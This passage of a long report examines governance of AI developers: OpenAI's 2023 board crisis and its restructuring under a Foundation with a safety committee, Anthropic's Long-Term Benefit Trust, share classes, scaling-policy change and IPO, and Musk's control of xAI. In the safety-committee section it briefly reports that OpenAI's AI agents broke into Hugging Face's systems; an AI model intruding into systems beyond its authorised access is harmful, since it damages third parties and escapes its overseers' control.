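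The board had the legal right to refuse. But if it had refused and the staff had carried out their threat, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few researchers. Microsoft, which already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, would have employed the researchers who left. They would have continued the same work inside an ordinary public company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. So even a director who cared only about safety had a good reason to give in.

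The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Altman accepted an investigation and had no seat on the board until it ended in March 2024. But the directors had failed to keep him out of the company, and any later board would know that the staff could threaten to resign again.

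### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's need for money soon put the nonprofit's legal rights in question too. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without caps on profit, as a scholar of nonprofits explained in The Conversation in February 2026. *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the old structure made investors nervous, and that part of the $40 billion SoftBank agreed to invest in April 2025 also depended on changing it.

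In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would receive shares to fund charitable work in fields such as health and education, but it would no longer oversee the company.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to OpenAI's plan to recapitalize, because attorneys general supervise charities and OpenAI is a Delaware charity based in California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan, and hired the investment bank Moelis to help assess it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran a separate investigation.

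In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta, in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the organisation's charitable focus. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change of plan to pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

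The attorneys general could go to court to stop a charity from giving up its assets, and a long lawsuit could have cost OpenAI its investors' money. They were also in a stronger position than Musk, a donor who had waited too long to sue, because they could review the transaction before it took place.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in October 2025 in return for commitments from OpenAI. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), these protect safety and charitable assets and include a promise that OpenAI would stay in California. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the plan, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*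 (2025).

### Shares that pay and shares that vote

After the restructuring, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. OpenAI's shares do not carry one vote each. If they did, the article in The Conversation would be roughly right to conclude that the nonprofit had "given up nearly three-quarters of its control".

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice bases control of the company on a special class of shares, called Class N. While the Foundation holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Microsoft's larger stake entitles it to more of the profits, but not to appoint any directors. The Foundation would still appoint the whole board even if new shares diluted its stake to 10%.

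The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create more Class N shares. It needs approval to create any new shares that vote on directors, except for some Class B shares. The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but does not use that word for its power to remove them, which leaves open whether other shareholders can also remove directors. The Foundation's board may also decide to give up the Foundation's Class N shares.

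The percentage matters for money. Under the old rules, the nonprofit was due everything above the caps on investors' returns. The restructuring abolished the caps and gave it ordinary shares instead. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the caps would have let investors and staff keep $1 trillion in total, and ignore any later issue of shares:

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
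|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | about $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation gains from the exchange if OpenAI becomes a very large company, but loses if OpenAI creates wealth on the scale its founders predicted. It would recover part of that loss through its rights to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. With the cap in place, OpenAI might also never have raised enough money to reach $10 trillion.

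Other charities have kept more after such conversions. The article in The Conversation cites Health Net, a Californian health insurer that became a for-profit company in 1992. Regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation, which ended up with majority control as well as most of the money.

### The safety committee

The Foundation's most specific power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to reduce a risk and can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings, and the company must give him the same information it gives its directors.

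On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to balance the two. If a model seemed dangerous, for example, OpenAI's directors could not count the revenue lost by delaying it as a reason to release it. But OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", so the rule's reach is unclear. Delaying a dangerous model clearly falls under the rule, but signing a military contract or building a data centre might not.

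Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said he had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports this testimony in a review of how OpenAI has kept its commitments, and counts it as compliance. The testimony is the best evidence that the committee has real as well as formal control, although OpenAI has not said which models it delayed or for how long.

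The power to delay a release is also easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the earlier directors tried in 2023. The dismissal gave the staff a reason to revolt, whereas few engineers would resign because a model came out three weeks late.

The committee can only act on what it knows, though. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Employees had noticed related problems for weeks, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they told the committee. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation.

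Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain saw this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not take the Foundation's oversight seriously. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so his remark may mean less than that. But it is consistent with the Foundation's hiring, which has included people to give away money and, as far as outsiders can tell, nobody to oversee the company.

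### Directors on both sides

In October 2025 Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find at least one more such director. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two banking executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*), but each joined both boards.

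In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed its second separate director, Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the American government. He joined the safety committee and may observe the company's board meetings without voting. In its announcement, the Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate and said that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger.

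Christiano's appointment met the memorandum's requirement about six weeks early. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the settlement's first year. Six votes make a majority, so these nine can decide anything without Kolter or Christiano. If the Foundation considered dismissing the company's board for neglecting the mission, most of its directors would be voting on their own removal.

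One argument for some overlap between the two boards is that directors who attend the company's meetings learn far more than outsiders would, and the board of 2023 complained of knowing too little. Kolter and Christiano have observer rights, which are meant to give them the information without the conflict of interest, and OpenAI could extend the same rights to more directors. The memorandum instead requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. The company's own compliance officer helps provide this training.

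Some directors also have outside business interests. Using evidence from the Musk case, *OpenAI Report Card* notes that two directors, Altman and D'Angelo, own shares in the chip company Cerebras, as does Brockman, an executive who is not on the board. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the settlement. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that works with OpenAI, and Vélez and Vince run companies that buy from OpenAI. None of this proves that any director has put private gain first. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

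### The missing word "safely"

In its tax forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the form for 2024, which it filed in late 2025, the mission became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". A scholar writing in The Conversation noticed the change and argued that OpenAI now put profit ahead of safety. He also thought it would be hard to hold the nonprofit's board or the company's board accountable for safety if neither organisation's mission mentions it.

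The newer wording is almost the same as that of OpenAI's 2018 charter, so OpenAI did not invent it for the restructuring. Taylor repeated it in March 2026 in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, and OpenAI's website still describes safety as part of pursuing the mission. The specific duty in the memorandum also binds the company's directors, whatever the tax form says. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who is otherwise critical of OpenAI's structure, told Gioino that he did not think dropping the word would make "a huge difference".

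The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" has received less attention but reflects a larger change. The company now has shareholders whose profits are uncapped, and its directors may consider those shareholders' interests except on matters of safety and security.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student, argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that giving a mission's guardians power over investors can backfire. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would end the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the partner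 permanent rights. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company, but he is still there, and they and many safety researchers have left. Fried thinks today's directors are no more constrained than those of 2023. Even if they are unlikely to do anything drastic, he thinks their successors might.

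Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, so the pattern rests on very few cases. It is also hard to know how much the failed dismissal harmed safety. Some researchers, including the founders of Anthropic, had left OpenAI over disagreements about safety years earlier, and others might have left anyway. D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman, is still a director.

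Fried worries that the Foundation's directors have too much freedom to act against investors. Not For Private Gain raises the opposite concern, that they never will. Both could be right, since the directors hold very strong legal powers and most have close ties to the company. Such a board may do nothing for years and then act unexpectedly if its membership changes.

### A $167 billion charity

The Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was in shares and $26.8 billion was in rights to further shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

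That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Foundation received its shares only in late October 2025 and must sell or borrow against them before it can spend their value. Its giving had also grown from $7.6 million in 2024. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that $40.5 million, most of the 2025 money, went to 208 community organisations.

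In March 2026 the Foundation promised to give at least $1 billion over the following year, mainly for health research, the effects of AI on jobs, and protection against the dangers of AI. It had already pledged $25 billion for similar causes without setting a date (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). At $1 billion a year, fulfilling that pledge would take 25 years. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year, which on assets of $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. Not For Private Gain finds the slow pace odd in an organisation whose leaders expect AGI very soon.

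The coalition also asks whether some of this spending helps the company more than the public. The Foundation paid to become a founding partner of RAISE US, a charity that helps American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appeared to contribute from company funds. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their shares, but has not said whose shares it would give. If all of those shares came from the Foundation, it would lose about a fifth of its original stake.

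### The share offering

OpenAI filed for a public share offering in June 2026 and hoped to complete it that year. It now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reports that Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" in September. That month OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. In early December it was still trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

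OpenAI needs investors' money because it has agreed to spend around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November, nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Investors who are harder to persuade can ask for better terms, as they did in 2024, when they made their funding conditional on a new corporate structure.

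No change to the Foundation's voting rights had become public by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the safety committee's powers would survive the offering. Fried told Gioino that if the structure lowers the price investors will pay, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to amend the agreement. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its right to appoint directors. The memorandum does not let Bonta veto the surrender of that right, but he keeps his ordinary powers over charities and could go to court. His office is already investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

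## Anthropic and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2021–2026

Anthropic makes the Claude AI models. Seven people from OpenAI founded it in 2021 to build the same kind of technology more carefully. In 2023 they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group with no financial stake in the company, and began to give it the power to choose most of the directors. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in the largest offering on record. The trust kept its seats on the board, and the founders took a majority of the votes on most other matters that shareholders decide.

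### Why seven people left OpenAI

Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. They left with five colleagues over disagreements about AI safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Dario Amodei has since said in interviews that it was more productive to start a company with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

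The founders argued that powerful AI was coming whatever they did, so it was better to have careful developers among the leaders. Altman had made much the same argument to Musk in 2015, when the developer he worried about was Google. Anthropic's founders also hoped that competitors would copy a careful company's safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

Critics doubt that Anthropic's split from OpenAI changed much. Karen Hao, the journalist who compared AI companies to empires, sees little substantive difference between the two, since both set out to build ever larger models. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding another team usually increases the danger unless that team is exceptionally careful or able.

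The early record partly supports the founders. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until after ChatGPT had started the rush to release chatbots. But by 2023 it was raising money to compete with the leading AI companies. In a pitch document that TechCrunch obtained that April, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Nothing known in 2023 could support so definite a forecast, and so far it looks wrong, since the leading companies kept overtaking one another throughout 2026.

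In November 2023 Amodei rejected a proposal to merge with OpenAI, whose board had just dismissed Altman. A merger might have left one fewer team in the race. But most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to move to Microsoft, so Anthropic might have merged with a company with few employees left and still had to compete with the same people at Microsoft.

### Money without votes

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and funds research on the dangers of AI, led the first large investment in May 2021. Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024) puts that round at $124.6 million. A year later Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, FTX, supplied about $500 million. Bankman-Fried shared the founders' interest in AI safety, but Amodei later said he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares.

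FTX collapsed that November, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing customers' money. The bankrupt company's administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Because the shares had no votes, neither Bankman-Fried nor the buyers gained a say in how Anthropic was run. Anthropic's founders had limited Bankman-Fried's power before they needed his money again, which OpenAI's founders failed to do with Musk.

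Later investors were far richer. Amazon had committed $8 billion by November 2024. Google had invested more than $3 billion by early 2025 and owned about 14% of Anthropic. Court documents reported by the *New York Times* showed that Google had no votes, board seat or right to observe board meetings. In April 2026 Google promised up to $40 billion more, $30 billion of it dependent on performance targets. Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $15 billion after Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

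### Five classes of shares

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Willison (2026) compared successive versions of its stated purpose. In 2021 it was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and the company later changed this to humanity's long-term benefit. Neither version contains the word "safely", which critics faulted OpenAI for dropping from its own mission.

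Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, divides the company's shares into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
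| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The founders' company holds a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares Anthropic issues to new investors. If the Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 12.05 billion.

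Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can usually decide. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A holders voted, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Dario Amodei cannot control the company on his own, which *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (The Straits Times) contrasts with Musk's power at SpaceX.

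The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their vote. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven founders, including some options. At the offer price, these were worth about $141 billion, or about 9% of the company if all options and similar rights are counted as shares. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but the pledge does not reduce their votes.

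Anthropic says the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* objects that public shareholders have to take this on faith. Investors with preferred shares used to elect one director, but the founders now have enough votes to fill that seat too.

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, but no class of its shares represents people outside the company and its investors. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. The trust is supposed to consider the public's interests, but its trustees, who serve one-year terms, elect their own successors. By the standard applied to OpenAI and DeepMind, this is overreach, because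 a few people are taking risks that affect everyone, and they or their appointees chose the overseers.

### If the trust wanted a new chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. But it can elect four of the seven directors, and those four could vote to replace him even if all seven founders objected, outvoting the three directors the founders elect. If one of the four refused, the trustees could replace that director. The founders could not use their 50.1% to remove any of the trust's directors.

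Jay Kreps, a director whom the trust had chosen, resigned in May 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in October that the trust had not replaced him, which left its directors with only three of six votes. The chief executive could then break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own job. Even then, a tied vote would not have dismissed him. So for several months the trust could not have counted on its own directors to win a vote, even though it had the right to choose a majority of the board.

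With all four seats filled, the trust would probably win the first vote. The founders still have enough votes to keep Amodei on the board, and they could also try to take away the trust's power. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust after the offering, but he does not give the majority they would need. The cover page of the prospectus says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

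The size of that majority could decide the dispute. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had no vote, but their threat to leave forced the board to take Altman back. At Anthropic, employees may be able to help the founders defeat the trust without anyone resigning. If most of them supported Amodei, he would probably return or the trust would back down, but the trustees would have a much better chance if employees were divided.

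### Is the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitored AI companies' safety promises, argued in May 2024 that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had disclosed that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it had not said how large. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether investors could easily remove the trust or would need near-unanimity to do so.

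Anthropic publicly explained that the arrangement was an experiment and needed a way to correct mistakes. It said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it also said the trustees' financial independence from the company was meant to help them balance the interests of the public and shareholders.

The following month, Stein-Perlman (2024) reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on charter documents he had obtained from the state of Delaware. The documents contained the thresholds, and he found it slightly reassuring that they contained nothing worse. According to Longterm Wiki, the rule that applied from November 2025 offered two routes, one requiring holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock and the other requiring 85% of all voting power. Stein-Perlman reported that changing the relevant articles also required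 at least 75% of the board. On a full board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three of the four elected by the trust.

Stein-Perlman remained concerned, partly because the documents seemed inconsistent. One article appeared to let the trust's shares exist forever unless the trust agreed to convert them, a reading he said "seems crazy". In October 2026 loops similarly found no way in the charter for shareholders to override the trust, and inferred that the override rule must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

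The prospectus answers part of the 2024 argument. The trust has a real legal power, and people who buy Class A shares cannot outvote it to pursue higher profits. But if Mowshowitz is right about the override, the trust depends on the continued consent of the founders or many employees. In that case, it can protect Anthropic's purpose from outside investors more reliably than from the people who run the company.

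*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a gradual increase in the number of directors the trust could elect. Its appointees in 2026 included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, became a trustee in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. Paul Christiano, an early trustee with a background in AI safety, left in 2024 and later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

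No dispute between the trust and Anthropic's management has become public. The trustees may have influenced decisions privately, but outsiders have seen no contested vote that would show whether the trustees would use their power.

### When most founders have gone

The Class F share loses its power if too few founders remain. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the process begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, the company takes back the share without paying for it. Class A shareholders would then decide general votes and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose.

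Ordinary shareholders would not gain any power until five of the group's seven members had left or lost their eligibility. With three members remaining, two could form a majority and direct 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

The trust would keep its right to elect most directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms. Only some seats would come up for election each year, so a new group of shareholders could not quickly replace all the directors they were entitled to elect. The trust would have more influence than it has now because it would no longer face a founders' bloc. But trustees who had deferred to the founders for years would have to start supervising managers who might be less attached to the original purpose.

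### The pledge to stop alone

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It borrowed the idea of safety levels, which also influenced the rules for recombinant DNA, from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy required Anthropic to protect its models better against theft and misuse as they became more dangerous. Anthropic promised to pause if the necessary safeguards were not ready.

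In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under version 3.0 of the policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the pledge with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

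Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if others carried on. The company argued that if a careful developer paused, it would leave the least careful ones to set the pace and would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This matches the racing model's prediction for rivals who know one another's strength.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, understood the reasoning but worried that danger could now grow gradually without a clear point at which the company had to stop. The timing also weakens Anthropic's case, because it removed the firm limit just as its models were becoming capable enough for the limit to matter. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and it knew that some might not follow its example.

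A promise is a weak check on a company that can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. Under the earlier policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees had no separate right to veto this one. The change was not necessarily made in bad faith, and the new reports may give outsiders more information about risk.

On the day of the share offering, Amodei made a new promise to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A few weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company but would not slow the wider race on its own. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would not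 train or release a system it considered unsafe, but that would leave the company to judge what is safe enough.

### The Defense Department's demand

In the same week that it relaxed the scaling policy, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the military use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. It had been supplying the model to the Defense Department, which now wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Parallax's *The Trust* points out that the company was not refusing to work with the armed forces in general.

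Both sides had a reasonable argument. The department said that a private supplier should not decide which lawful actions the military could take. The case for civilian control of the atomic bomb rested on a similar principle. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to choose targets without human involvement, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with personal data. Anthropic was also free to refuse a contract, and the department could buy from another supplier.

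President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, which went further than cancelling a contract. The department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could have forced military contractors to avoid the company too. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California suspended the measures in March. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that on 27 August 2026 the court ruled the designation unlawful retaliation and closed the case.

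The ruling covered only the California case. Anthropic had challenged a related order separately in the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the order while the case continued. Relations with the government were still a concern in late October, when Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) headlined their article about the prospectus *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*.

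The dispute is the clearest evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a large loss to keep a restriction. It also shows how little one company's restriction can achieve. The department had other suppliers for classified work, because OpenAI, Google and xAI signed agreements on broader terms. A court protected Anthropic from punishment, but it could not make the government buy Claude or accept the same limits from other companies.

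### The share offering and $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares were priced at $83 and began trading at $111.50. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

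Most of these companies make chips or rent out computers, and Anthropic has promised to buy both. Its purchase and lease commitments came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, and it must pay $69.8 billion of that within twelve months. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A year at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, so it is in no immediate danger of running out of money.

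The commitments still make slowing down more expensive. If Anthropic paused training for a year, it could use some of the machines to serve customers, but it would have to keep paying most of its bills. According to Mowshowitz, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. A board that took the mission seriously could pause anyway, and the founders' votes would protect it from angry shareholders, but the company would still owe its suppliers.

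The suppliers have no direct vote through Class N, but they have other influence. Google rents computers to Anthropic, owns a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and competes with Claude through Gemini. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. Anthropic also expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on compute from Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI, which is another direct competitor.

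PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) found before the filing that either side could end the SpaceXAI contract with 90 days' notice, and estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* put the contract at a reported $1.25 billion a month, so SpaceXAI would also lose a large customer if it ended. Because Anthropic buys from several suppliers, none has as much power over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2019. But all of them profit when Anthropic uses more compute, and those that own its shares have a second reason to want it to grow.

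Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, far less than the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI. The fund would give some of the company's wealth to good causes without giving the people affected by Claude any say in how quickly Anthropic builds its next model.

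## xAI and DeepSeek: laboratories under one founder

xAI and DeepSeek are artificial intelligence companies that each began in 2023 under one rich founder. Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, started xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in the Chinese city of Hangzhou with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. Neither man gave a board, trust or charity the right to overrule him. xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, where he holds more than 80% of the votes, and Liang still controls DeepSeek after raising billions of dollars from outside investors in 2026.

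### Why Musk started another laboratory

X.AI Corp. was formed in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to state records in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023). About two weeks later, Musk signed an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. His own company had no model yet, so the letter did not affect it, and a pause by the leaders would have given a newcomer time to catch up.

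In April Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" as an alternative to OpenAI's and Google's. He argued that a machine trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because people are an interesting part of it. He had no experiment to support this, and the argument is weak because finding something interesting doesn't prevent killing it, as when biologists kill mice for research.

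xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. Its charter committed it to "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", and The Decoder reported that state law required an outsider to assess its record every year. The company gave up this status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. A year later, xAI's own lawyers still described it in court as a benefit corporation. Outsiders can rarely enforce such a status, but giving it up ended the yearly assessments.

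### From investors to SpaceX

xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. It added $10 billion in mid-2025, half of it debt, and $20 billion in January 2026. Some of this came from SpaceX and Tesla, both of which Musk ran. In March 2025 xAI also took over his social network, X, formerly Twitter.

SpaceX absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk said the purpose was to launch data centres into space (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). The merger also gave xAI a source of funding it badly needed. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX's AI division lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Starlink,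 the satellite internet service that brought in nearly 70% of the group's revenue in 2025, now helps to pay for Grok.

Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before it sold shares to the public, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share after the offering at about 82.4%. His Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the directors on their own. At Anthropic, the trust can elect most of the directors.

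Musk told *The Economist* in July that he needed this control to "focus on long term", meaning five to ten years, according to Webull. Public shareholders can do little if they disagree, and RTÉ reports that the company's rules also force some of their legal claims into arbitration. Staff have not restrained him either. Half of xAI's twelve founding members had left by February 2026, and he carried on. OpenAI's staff had more power in 2023 because they threatened to leave together.

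### The gas turbines in Memphis

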